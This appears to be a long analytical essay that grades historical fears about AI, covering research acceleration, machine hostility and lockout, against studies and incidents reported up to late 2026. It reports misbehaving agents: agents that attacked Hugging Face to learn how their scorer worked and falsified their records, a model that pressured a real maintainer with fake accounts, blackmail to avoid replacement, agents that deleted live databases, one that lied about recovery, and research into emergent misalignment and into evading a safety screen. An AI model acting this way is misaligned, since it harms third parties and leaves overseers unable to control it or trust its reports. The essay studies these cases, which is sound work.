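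The public part of the case rests mostly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, and the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

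Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can check the index but not the reasons that persuaded METR. The index also has no natural unit, so gaining points twice as fast need not mean that research is going twice as fast.

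Even with these reservations, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

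Controlled experiments would give stronger evidence than an index, but they have become hard to run. METR began one in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. By February 2026 it had decided that the data were unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiment would tend to understate the speedup.

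### Choosing experiments and having ideas

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding, on eight research tasks that were kept unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. The tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described its experiments in words, and the same second model always wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

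The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would typically need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 40. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

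The same study found that the quality of the final result, regardless of chip time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching a result that an expert could reach, but their best results have improved no faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model search the literature and sort 540 submissions by how much of each was original. Some only tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts, and some changed a part. None contained an invented part, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts invented nothing either, so the result does not clearly show a limit on machines. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

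The strongest evidence against the idea that machines can do AI research comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could discover a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results did not measure the ability to discover it.

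Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar verdict with a different method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents two research questions from papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public, then asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. In November 2026 the company Synthetic Sciences set 25 research challenges in which agents had twelve hours and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

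These negative results are narrower than they sound. Epoch AI used one human discovery as its standard, Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, and both tested models that their makers have since replaced. But the results agree with one in *TasteVal*. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, so that models had to work out what counted as progress, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with only four tasks that drop could be chance. Machines do best when somebody has already decided what to measure, and deciding that is a large part of research.

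None of this lowers the grade for the claim that machines would help to build better machines, since the claim was only that they would help, and they do. It deserves modest credit, though, because engineers were already using computers to lay out chips in the 1980s, so a weak reading of it scores 1 for surprise. A stronger reading, that machines would do the research itself, scores about 3, since Good had published the idea in 1965.

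### Why no machine rewrites itself

Berglas imagined self-improvement as a programmer improving a program. He estimated that the genetic difference between the "software" of humans and chimpanzees might be as little as 0.01 megabytes, and inferred that a few clever insights might solve AI suddenly. If intelligence were a short program, a machine that programmed as well as a person could read its own code, find something to improve and run the better version within hours.

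Today's language models don't work like that. Their abilities lie in numbers set by training, and changing the fairly short code that runs them does little to improve those abilities. No person or model can yet look through the numbers and see which ones to change to make the model cleverer. Berglas knew about neural networks but thought their use for higher-level reasoning was "probably limited".

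An agent can work on the next model. It can make the training program more efficient, remove bad text from the training data, write practice problems, or run a small experiment to see whether a new method helps. Staff then choose which of these changes to include in a large training run, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, and they test the resulting model afterward. The improved system is a successor that a company built with the old system's help, and the old system itself does not change.

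METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute, a measure that combines the two main sources of AI improvement, more computing power and better methods. Growth in effective compute is the factor by which developers would have had to multiply an older model's computing power to match a newer model using only the older model's methods. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute grew fourfold. An AI system that writes better code can contribute directly to better methods, but adding computing power requires somebody to buy chips, find electricity and put up a building.

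This is why the claim that a machine would rewrite its own program fails, while the claim that machines would help build machines holds up. Berglas's proposed ban on faster chips fits the real process better than his story does, because it is easier to deny processing power to a model that depends on huge training runs than to a short program that runs on a desktop computer.

Whether machines will improve themselves without people is still an open question. Anthropic defines full self-improvement as a system that autonomously designs and develops its successor, and writes, "We are not there yet." It adds that this is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The trend in OpenAI's figures also points toward it, but the rejected papers show how much is still missing.

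### Hours, days or years

Terminator 2 is the only popular version of this fear that gives a number, with Skynet becoming self-aware 25 days after it is switched on. Machines were clearly taking part in their own development by the time OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with helping to create itself. Ten months later, people still choose the projects, pay for the chips and decide what to release. If we count from when machines began to improve machines, the claim that they would overtake people within hours or days has failed.

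A defender of Berglas could say that the period his forecast covers has not begun, because he expected only small improvements at first and a rapid rise later. That is a fair reading of his text, but under it the forecast applies only after machines can do all the research themselves, so nothing that has happened yet could count for or against it.

Partial automation does not produce a sudden leap, because the remaining work still takes time. Suppose machines did 46 percent of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 54, so research would go 1/(1 − 0.46) = 1.85 times as fast. At 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. To fit a year's research into a day, machines would have to do about 99.7 percent of the work instantly.

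The 46 percent in this example is OpenAI's figure for October. It covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over and that would take a person two to four hours, not all research work. It counts tasks rather than the time they would have taken, and it leaves out the time people spend describing a task, checking the result, choosing a research question or waiting for a training run to finish. The example's result of 1.85 is close to METR's 1.9 for Anthropic only by coincidence, because the two numbers concern different companies and measure different things.

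The hours-or-days version of the fear failed, but the slower process can still do harm. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist responded to the acceleration by calling for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules. Progress at twice the old pace is enough to strain a regulator that takes two years to write a rule. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he also lists ways that could be wrong.

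### The test for an explosion

The remaining claim is that each improvement will speed up the next. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If better software makes the systems twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But good ideas also get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

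Economists and forecasters express this as a single number, usually written *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency *S* therefore grows as total effort *E* to the power *r*. Because the AI systems are doing the research, *E* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2 to the power (1 − *r*)/*r* times as long as the one before.

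- If *r* is 1, growth is exponential.
- If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last, and the result is an intelligence explosion.
- If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer than the last, and progress fades.

Passing this test would still not produce the film's timetable. With *r* at 1.2, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, take 6.3 times as long as the first doubling. If the first took four months, the thousandfold gain would take about two years. Even with *r* at 2, it would take thirteen months. For an explosion to last only hours, the first doubling would also have to take hours, and no published measurement of AI research comes close to that.

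Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a central value of about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These estimates come from years when people did the research, and they depend on rough guesses about how much effort they put in.

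Newer evidence has raised some estimates. In the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of how AI progress may unfold, there was a 51 percent chance that better choice of experiments would be enough on its own to keep research accelerating. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the model, the chance rose to 88 percent, and the median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that a skill they measured on one chip, with quick and clear scores, grows just as fast in the much larger and messier experiments at AI companies.

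METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up does not show that *r* is above 1 either. The test assumes a fixed supply of chips, but AI companies have kept adding computing power. If inputs grow fast enough, progress can accelerate for years with *r* below 1, then fade when money or electricity runs short. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

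The main objection to an explosion is that a shortage of computing power would limit it. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If better software gave a company a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run their tests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for this effect in 2025 in data from four leading AI developers, and their answer depended on the model they used. In one version, extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips, but in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, they could not.

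OpenAI's researchers seem to value both chips and agents highly. Asked hypothetically in the company's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the coding agents. This suggests that agents can now make up for the loss of some computing power, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if a company had to replace most of it.

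Better judgment could also let a company get more research out of its chips. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as running them on chips twice as fast, and a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. To test this ability, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their study. The best models had closed about half the gap in accuracy between a crude guess, that the next score would equal the last one, and the limit set by random variation between runs. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by about October 2030. But predicting a small experiment on one chip is much easier than predicting how a new method will behave in a training run thousands of times larger, and AI companies can least afford to repeat those large runs.

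## Scoring the fear that machines would despise people

Popular writers disagreed about why machines would hurt people. Some imagined that machines would hate people, and others that machines would look down on them for being less intelligent. Krauthammer was most afraid of machines with no feelings at all.

### Hatred, superiority and cold logic

One of the best-known hateful machines is Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, a program that hunts human rebels and tells a prisoner that humanity is a plague. Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967) goes further, with a computer that keeps the last few people alive to torture them. But *The Matrix* is only partly about hatred. Smith is the one disgusted by people, while the machines as a group farm humans for energy, which they could do without disliking them.

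The superiority version is Warwick's warning, in Connor's report of the 1995 speech, that machines might treat people as people treat animals. People keep cats, farm pigs, poison rats, and drain marshes without considering the frogs. Intelligence doesn't decide how each animal is treated, since people in many countries eat pigs and keep dogs although pigs are about as clever. The treatment depends more on what people want from the animal and whether it is in their way. The comparison is therefore a poor reason to expect clever machines to despise people for being less intelligent, though it does give good reason to doubt that they would automatically be kind.

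Sceptics said that a machine might one day be subtle and even conscious, but would never feel pain, guilt or joy. In his Washington Examiner essay, Krauthammer suspected that they were right and thought this made the prospect worse, because people would then share the planet with creatures that surpassed them in logic and lacked the feelings that "humanize human beings". He thought machines might take perhaps a few centuries to develop self-awareness and a will of their own. He gave no reason for such a creature to attack people, though it would need one even if no guilt restrained it.

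The risk theorists supplied the missing part, a goal that a machine could pursue with dangerous indifference to people. In 2003 Bostrom gave the example of a machine built to make paperclips that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI would neither love nor hate you, but that you are made of atoms it could use for something else.

### What Skynet wanted

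People whose work involved the risks of AI came to use this argument to distinguish their concerns from those in films. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed the "cartoon fear" that AIs would become spontaneously malicious. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. In 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said that stories in which robots develop a deep loathing for humanity had damaged work on AI risk.

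A pseudonymous essayist, skluug, collected these remarks in 2022 and replied that *The Terminator* contains no such hatred. In the first film, a soldier from the future says Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Skluug concludes that the plot is an example of instrumental convergence, in which an agent protects itself because that serves its goal, and that the critics may be confusing the film with *The Matrix*.

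skluug is right about the hatred, since both speeches describe self-preservation. The claim about instrumental convergence is weaker, because instrumental convergence treats survival as a means to some further goal, and Skynet has no such goal in either speech. Skynet may simply want to live, as an animal does. The essay's other example, the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), fits much better. HAL turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which would put the mission at risk. The difference matters for safety because a designer could hope to leave out a survival instinct but not the mission.

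What a film's script explains also differs from what its audience remembers. The Terminator films spend a minute or so on Skynet's reasons and hours on armed robots, which people fight and sometimes beat. A viewer could easily come away thinking that the danger lies in metal bodies, or that courage would be enough to win. The essay grants that the war looks like a fair fight, and answers that a real one would therefore be worse than *The Terminator*. That addresses the size of the danger, but not where a worried viewer would look for it. When Connor compared Warwick's machines to the Terminator in 1995, he singled out a "killer instinct". The critics may therefore have described the popular fear correctly, even though they were wrong about Skynet.

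The essay's best defence of the comparison comes from a dispute over a scenario by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Dylan Matthews, a journalist, had written that an AI disaster would not look like The Terminator, and took Christiano to mean that AI systems would gain influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that influence included control of the military. At least one serious scenario therefore ends much as the film does, with machines using force, but it does not require them to hate people.

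The popular fear can now be split into claims about motive, meaning the reason that best explains what a system did, whether or not it feels anything. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, often at great length, and investigators can use that text as evidence of motive. The text can be incomplete or misleading, but Krauthammer had nothing like it for Deep Blue.

| Claim about motive | What would count against it | Grade in December 2026 |
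|---|---|---|
| Machines harm people because they hate them | Machines do harm, and the evidence points to other reasons | Failed |
| Machines express hatred of people | Models do so only when somebody asks them to | Held up in part |
| Machines treat people badly for being less intelligent | Machines with power over people reliably treat them well | Not yet settled |
| Machines attack people to avoid being switched off | Machines accept being switched off when they could prevent it | Held up in part |
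| Machines harm people without any hostility | The harm turns out to come from hostility | Held up |
| Machines reason by logic alone | Their reasoning is full of excuses | Failed |

The first grade is based on the harm recorded so far, so a later incident could reverse it. The fifth is weak evidence of foresight, because every machine that had injured anyone by 1997 had done so without hostility.

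### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on their ability to break into software. The company meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a motive that appears in none of the films.

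The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. Within hours the group worked out how to produce the code that would prove success on any task. They held it back because they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code they had obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face's computers largely because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a check of that record, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the code.

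METR had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

- 97 wanted information about the scorer, or access to it.
- 89 were looking for a solution, or for records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted tools or login details that the group could share.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

About 60 percent of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 percent mainly because of solutions or records. The rest were exploring, following another agent's instructions or trying to reset their tasks. Hostility towards Hugging Face, OpenAI or people in general was not among the categories.

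These counts are rough, because METR had no time to check them closely and relied for most of its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the test. But the agents had little reason to hide a grudge in their reasoning. Many of them worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, yet they seemed to assume that the scorer would not look at their reasoning, which makes it better evidence than if they had written it for an audience.

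Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another, which had gained access to an email account, considered writing to a researcher for permission to see some data. It asked the group first, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. But these concerns rarely changed much. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of bounds, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did.

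The agents were much more considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some did experiments that would probably end their own run so that others could learn from the results. One message asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away the time it had left, then apparently decided to keep its promise. The volunteers often had little to lose, though, because many believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing.

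The fear that machines would act to preserve themselves has more support, though it comes from experiments designed to provoke that behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm that planned to replace them. Many of the models resorted to blackmail in at least some runs. The claim gets a partial grade because this is Skynet's motive in a much milder form and an artificial setting.

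The Hugging Face records also count against Krauthammer's 1997 picture of purely logical machines. When agents discovered the message board, they responded with "OH MY GOD!", and they pressured one another by appealing to fairness and commitment. Nobody knows whether any feeling lay behind the words. But the agents were loyal to their group and gave little thought to anyone outside it, which resembles a human crowd more than the machines Krauthammer described. This isn't contempt either, since METR describes agents that failed to consider people but reports none that rated people as inferior.

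OpenAI and METR agreed on a short list of questions for the investigation. The list did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The records are therefore good evidence of why these agents attacked, but they provide little evidence of how far the agents would have gone.

### A real person on the other end

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a second case the same month. It had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure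 the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if the test's designers had made them up. If it really believed that, the incident would be closer to a mistake of fact than to any of the motives in the films. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary so that it doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation where it could not hurt anyone. In separate runs, they asked it directly whether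 the attack would do harm.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. Even with all sixteen, it still attacked in every sample. The rate fell to 3 runs in 25 only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack. They could not detect any effect of the existence of a human victim on what the model did.

That looks like indifference, but the attack rate alone can't rule out hatred. The model was already attacking every time, so a wish to hurt someone real could not have raised the rate. The model's excuses are more informative, because a model that wanted a real victim would have no reason to argue that the victim wasn't real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such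 assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of plainly invalid argument, and they only saw the model use them to conclude that the maintainer was simulated, never that the maintainer was real.

Pure indifference doesn't quite fit either. A machine indifferent to people, such as Bostrom's paperclip maker, would not need excuses for harming them. Mythos 5 had evidently learned that attacking real people is wrong, because it said so when asked, but during a hard task it found excuses not to apply that knowledge. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, though they could not test this without details of Anthropic's training.

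Other models had the same fault to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that the researchers tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that real people would be harmed. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 percent of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm, and in the rest the model never mentioned that it might hurt someone. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested.

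Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar faults in four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic identified biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real, and "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness is a better word than indifference for much of this behaviour, because a reckless driver knows that there may be children on the road and would rather not hit one, but takes the risk to save time.

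All these incidents happened in tests that asked models to hack something. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its test conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. So we can't infer from these incidents how often models behave like this in ordinary use. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the internet and found no further case as severe, but that search would have missed an angry model without a connection.

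### Machines that talk like villains

Nothing so far supports the idea of a machine that hates people, though machines have talked as if they did. In a famous case from February 2023, Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. During a long conversation, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It told a student who had published its hidden instructions that he was a threat to it. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it tended to pick up the tone of the person writing to it. The company limited conversations to five exchanges, and most of the strange behaviour stopped. The episode is weak evidence of hostility, because users had often been provoking the chatbot and it had no lasting memory that would let it hold a grudge.

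In 2025 hostile answers appeared without any provocation. For *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaved well, a little extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn the user about it. Nothing in this data concerned people, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, which historical figures it would invite to dinner and what it thought about humans and AIs. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. In other replies it recommended dangerous acts or picked leading Nazis as dinner guests.

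On eight questions that the researchers had selected, about 20 percent of the answers were misaligned, meaning that they clearly went against human interests. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. This is the fairer figure, because they chose the eight partly for being revealing. Each rate combines different faults, such as wanting to enslave humanity and giving bad medical advice, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a benchmark that breaks emergent misalignment into parts.

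The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code to teach a class about security. That copy did not turn hostile. This suggests that the first model's hostility came from what the code implied about its author, someone who would write insecure code without being asked, rather than from the flaws themselves.

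To predict text by all kinds of people, a language model has to infer what sort of person is writing, because a murderer's confession continues differently from a recipe. Later training gets the model to write like a helpful assistant, but it can still imitate other kinds of writers. Training on code with hidden flaws then rewards it for writing like someone who would deceive a user, and in the text it has learned from, such people tend to be unpleasant in other ways.

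A calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the author of some code is malicious, and that malicious authors hide a flaw half the time while honest ones leave one in by accident 1 percent of the time. One flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, which raises the probability from 1 percent to about 34 percent. A second raises it to about 96 percent. If the user had asked for the flaw, honest authors would write it as readily as malicious ones, so the examples would not change the reader's estimate. Training adjusts numbers inside a model and doesn't perform this calculation, but the calculation matches the results of both versions of the experiment.

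Researchers at OpenAI found direct support for this explanation inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the model's internal activity before and after the harmful training. One pattern of activity, which they called a "toxic persona", had become stronger. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The model gave more misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened the pattern and fewer when they weakened it. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

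This hostility differs from the hatred in the films. Agent Smith has a history with human beings and a reason to be sick of them. The model in the experiment was helpful until somebody trained it on bad code, and it became helpful again after a few hundred good examples. It took on a hostile character without having any grievance, so popular authors were wrong about the cause of the hostility even where they were right about its tone. The hostility could still do harm, because an agent with access to tools could act in character too.

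Fiction can teach a model such a character without looking dangerous. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after repeated attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. It was trying to cause the damage and could practise against the screen, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary novels have this effect. But the result fits the persona explanation, since a story is an efficient way to teach a character.

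### Whether the stories helped to make themselves true

Language models learn from text that includes summaries of *The Terminator*, fan discussions of Skynet and decades of articles about machines turning on their makers. When a model generates a statement that AIs should enslave humanity, it may be reproducing how people have portrayed AIs, in which case the fear helped produce the evidence that seems to confirm it.

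For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about AI systems that behave well cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training, similar to what companies use to make assistants helpful, weakened both effects but did not remove them.

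The experiment shows that training a model on documents about AI can change how it behaves. It doesn't show how much of the hostility in any commercial model comes from films and newspaper columns, because the researchers used large quantities of documents written for the purpose, and models much smaller than those that companies sell. Training on documents may also do little for a model that has learned from experience that cheating is rewarded. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), extra training on artificial documents failed to protect models from the emergent misalignment that follows reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

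Hostile talk from language models is weak evidence that earlier writers understood machines, because their stories may have helped cause it. Similarly, someone who starts a bank run by announcing that the bank is about to fail makes a correct prediction without showing any insight into its accounts. Some of the hostility would probably have appeared anyway, since human writing has plenty of villains who aren't machines, and Betley's model admired Nazis as well as robot overlords. But the talk of machines ruling over people, which sounds most like the films, is also the part most likely to have come from them. It should therefore count for very little in favour of anyone who predicted it before 2010. It would have been remarkable to predict that machines might turn hostile from reading about hostile machines, but none of the popular authors in this comparison did.

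The same objection applies to the risk theorists, though with less force. Their essays on indifference and self-preservation are also in the training data, so a model that resorts to blackmail to avoid replacement may be following a pattern that Omohundro and Yudkowsky helped to establish. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain this way, because few of the many stories about rebellious computers involve breaking into a company to find out how a test is scored. The agents' training is a simpler explanation for that motive, since developers train such models on enormous numbers of tasks and reward them according to their scores.

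## Scoring the fear that machines would lock people out of their data and controls

Lockout means that people lose access to data, accounts or controls they need, either because of what a machine does or because they cannot do without the machine. It can happen even if the machine is not hostile to people.

The clearest warning from before 2010 is *Warnings of a Dark Future* (2006), a self-published essay by Harry Porter, a computer scientist at Portland State University. Porter imagined a virus that spreads to most of the computers on the internet and then lies dormant. Each copy would erase the hard disk and "lock up the computer screen" when a controlling program gave the command. Copies in cars or power stations could do worse. A program able to disable every computer at once could use that threat to make demands, and Porter thought people would find them hard to refuse, especially if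 the first ones were small. Its possible goals included its own survival, a supply of new chips and a human designer's wish to take over the world. He predicted that some such entity would become an unstoppable plague on humanity within the century.

In his 1997 article, Warwick expected readers to object that people can always switch a machine off. He replied that switching off the internet was "impossible" because it was too big and people depended on it too much, and that people would lose control altogether as they gave it more intelligence. He thought that intelligent networks with no way to act physically would be "limited to" taking over the banks and running the stock exchange.

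Kaczynski's passage, which Joy quoted in 2000, describes a slower process in which people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions are too complex for people to make and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Machines do not seize power, and people do not decide to hand it over. The second half of the passage, which Michna left out, describes an alternative in which people keep control of the machines, but only a "tiny elite" controls the large systems, and it no longer needs anyone else's work. Porter opens his essay with three sentences from the first half and credits them to Joy, so he was repeating Kaczynski's point about dependence.

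Michna also describes a cleaner who unplugged an office computer at a company where he had worked, which stopped a running job. Her employers reprimanded her so strongly that he doubted she would ever unplug one again. He wrote that anyone who keeps switching off computers will end up in jail. This is a good point about off-switches, because in his story other people protect the machine.

Some scholars rejected the fear altogether. *False Frankensteins*, an essay in a philosophy of technology journal, called the fear of depending on computers "completely backwards". It argued that computers are perfect slaves that carry out only the tasks people give them, "with neither initiative nor rebellion".

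Lockout can happen in three ways. A machine may decide to lock people out, people may use machines to lock out other people, or people may depend on a machine too much to give it up.

| Claim | What would count against it | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine cuts people off from their data without orders to do so | Agents with access to live data never destroy it | Held up |
| A machine locks people out on purpose | Models never do so when they have the chance | Held up in part |
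| A machine bargains with the access it controls | Machines that could do this do not try | Not yet settled |
| People use AI to shut other people out | Extortionists get no use from AI | Held up in part |
| Losing a machine that people rely on does serious harm | People go without it at little cost | Held up |
| People have to accept all of the machines' decisions | People overrule or replace important machines and carry on | Not yet settled |

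### Agents that destroyed data

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which an agent deleted a database that a business was using. An article on a Russian security site, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026), reports a fourth, involving a developer who had given Claude Opus 5 unlimited rights.

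| Case | What the agent did | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a freeze on changes | The platform's rollback function restored it |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran a command that deletes infrastructure, working from an out-of-date record of what existed | A day later, from a copy that Amazon's support staff held |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Found a login token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and the backups stored with it | The hosting company had its own backups |
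| A developer, July 2026 | Confused the live database with the test one | Backups restored only part of it |

In each case the agent chose a destructive step that nobody had asked for. The Replit agent had instructions to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies that belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the tool. It then told him, falsely, that the rollback would not work, which kept him from his data until he tried it anyway and recovered the records. Replit responded by separating its customers' test databases from their live ones and by building a planning-only mode for the agent.

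The claim in *False Frankensteins* that computers show no initiative has therefore not held up. But nothing suggests that any of the four agents wanted to deprive anyone of anything. When Lemkin questioned the Replit agent, it wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible confession to almost anything.

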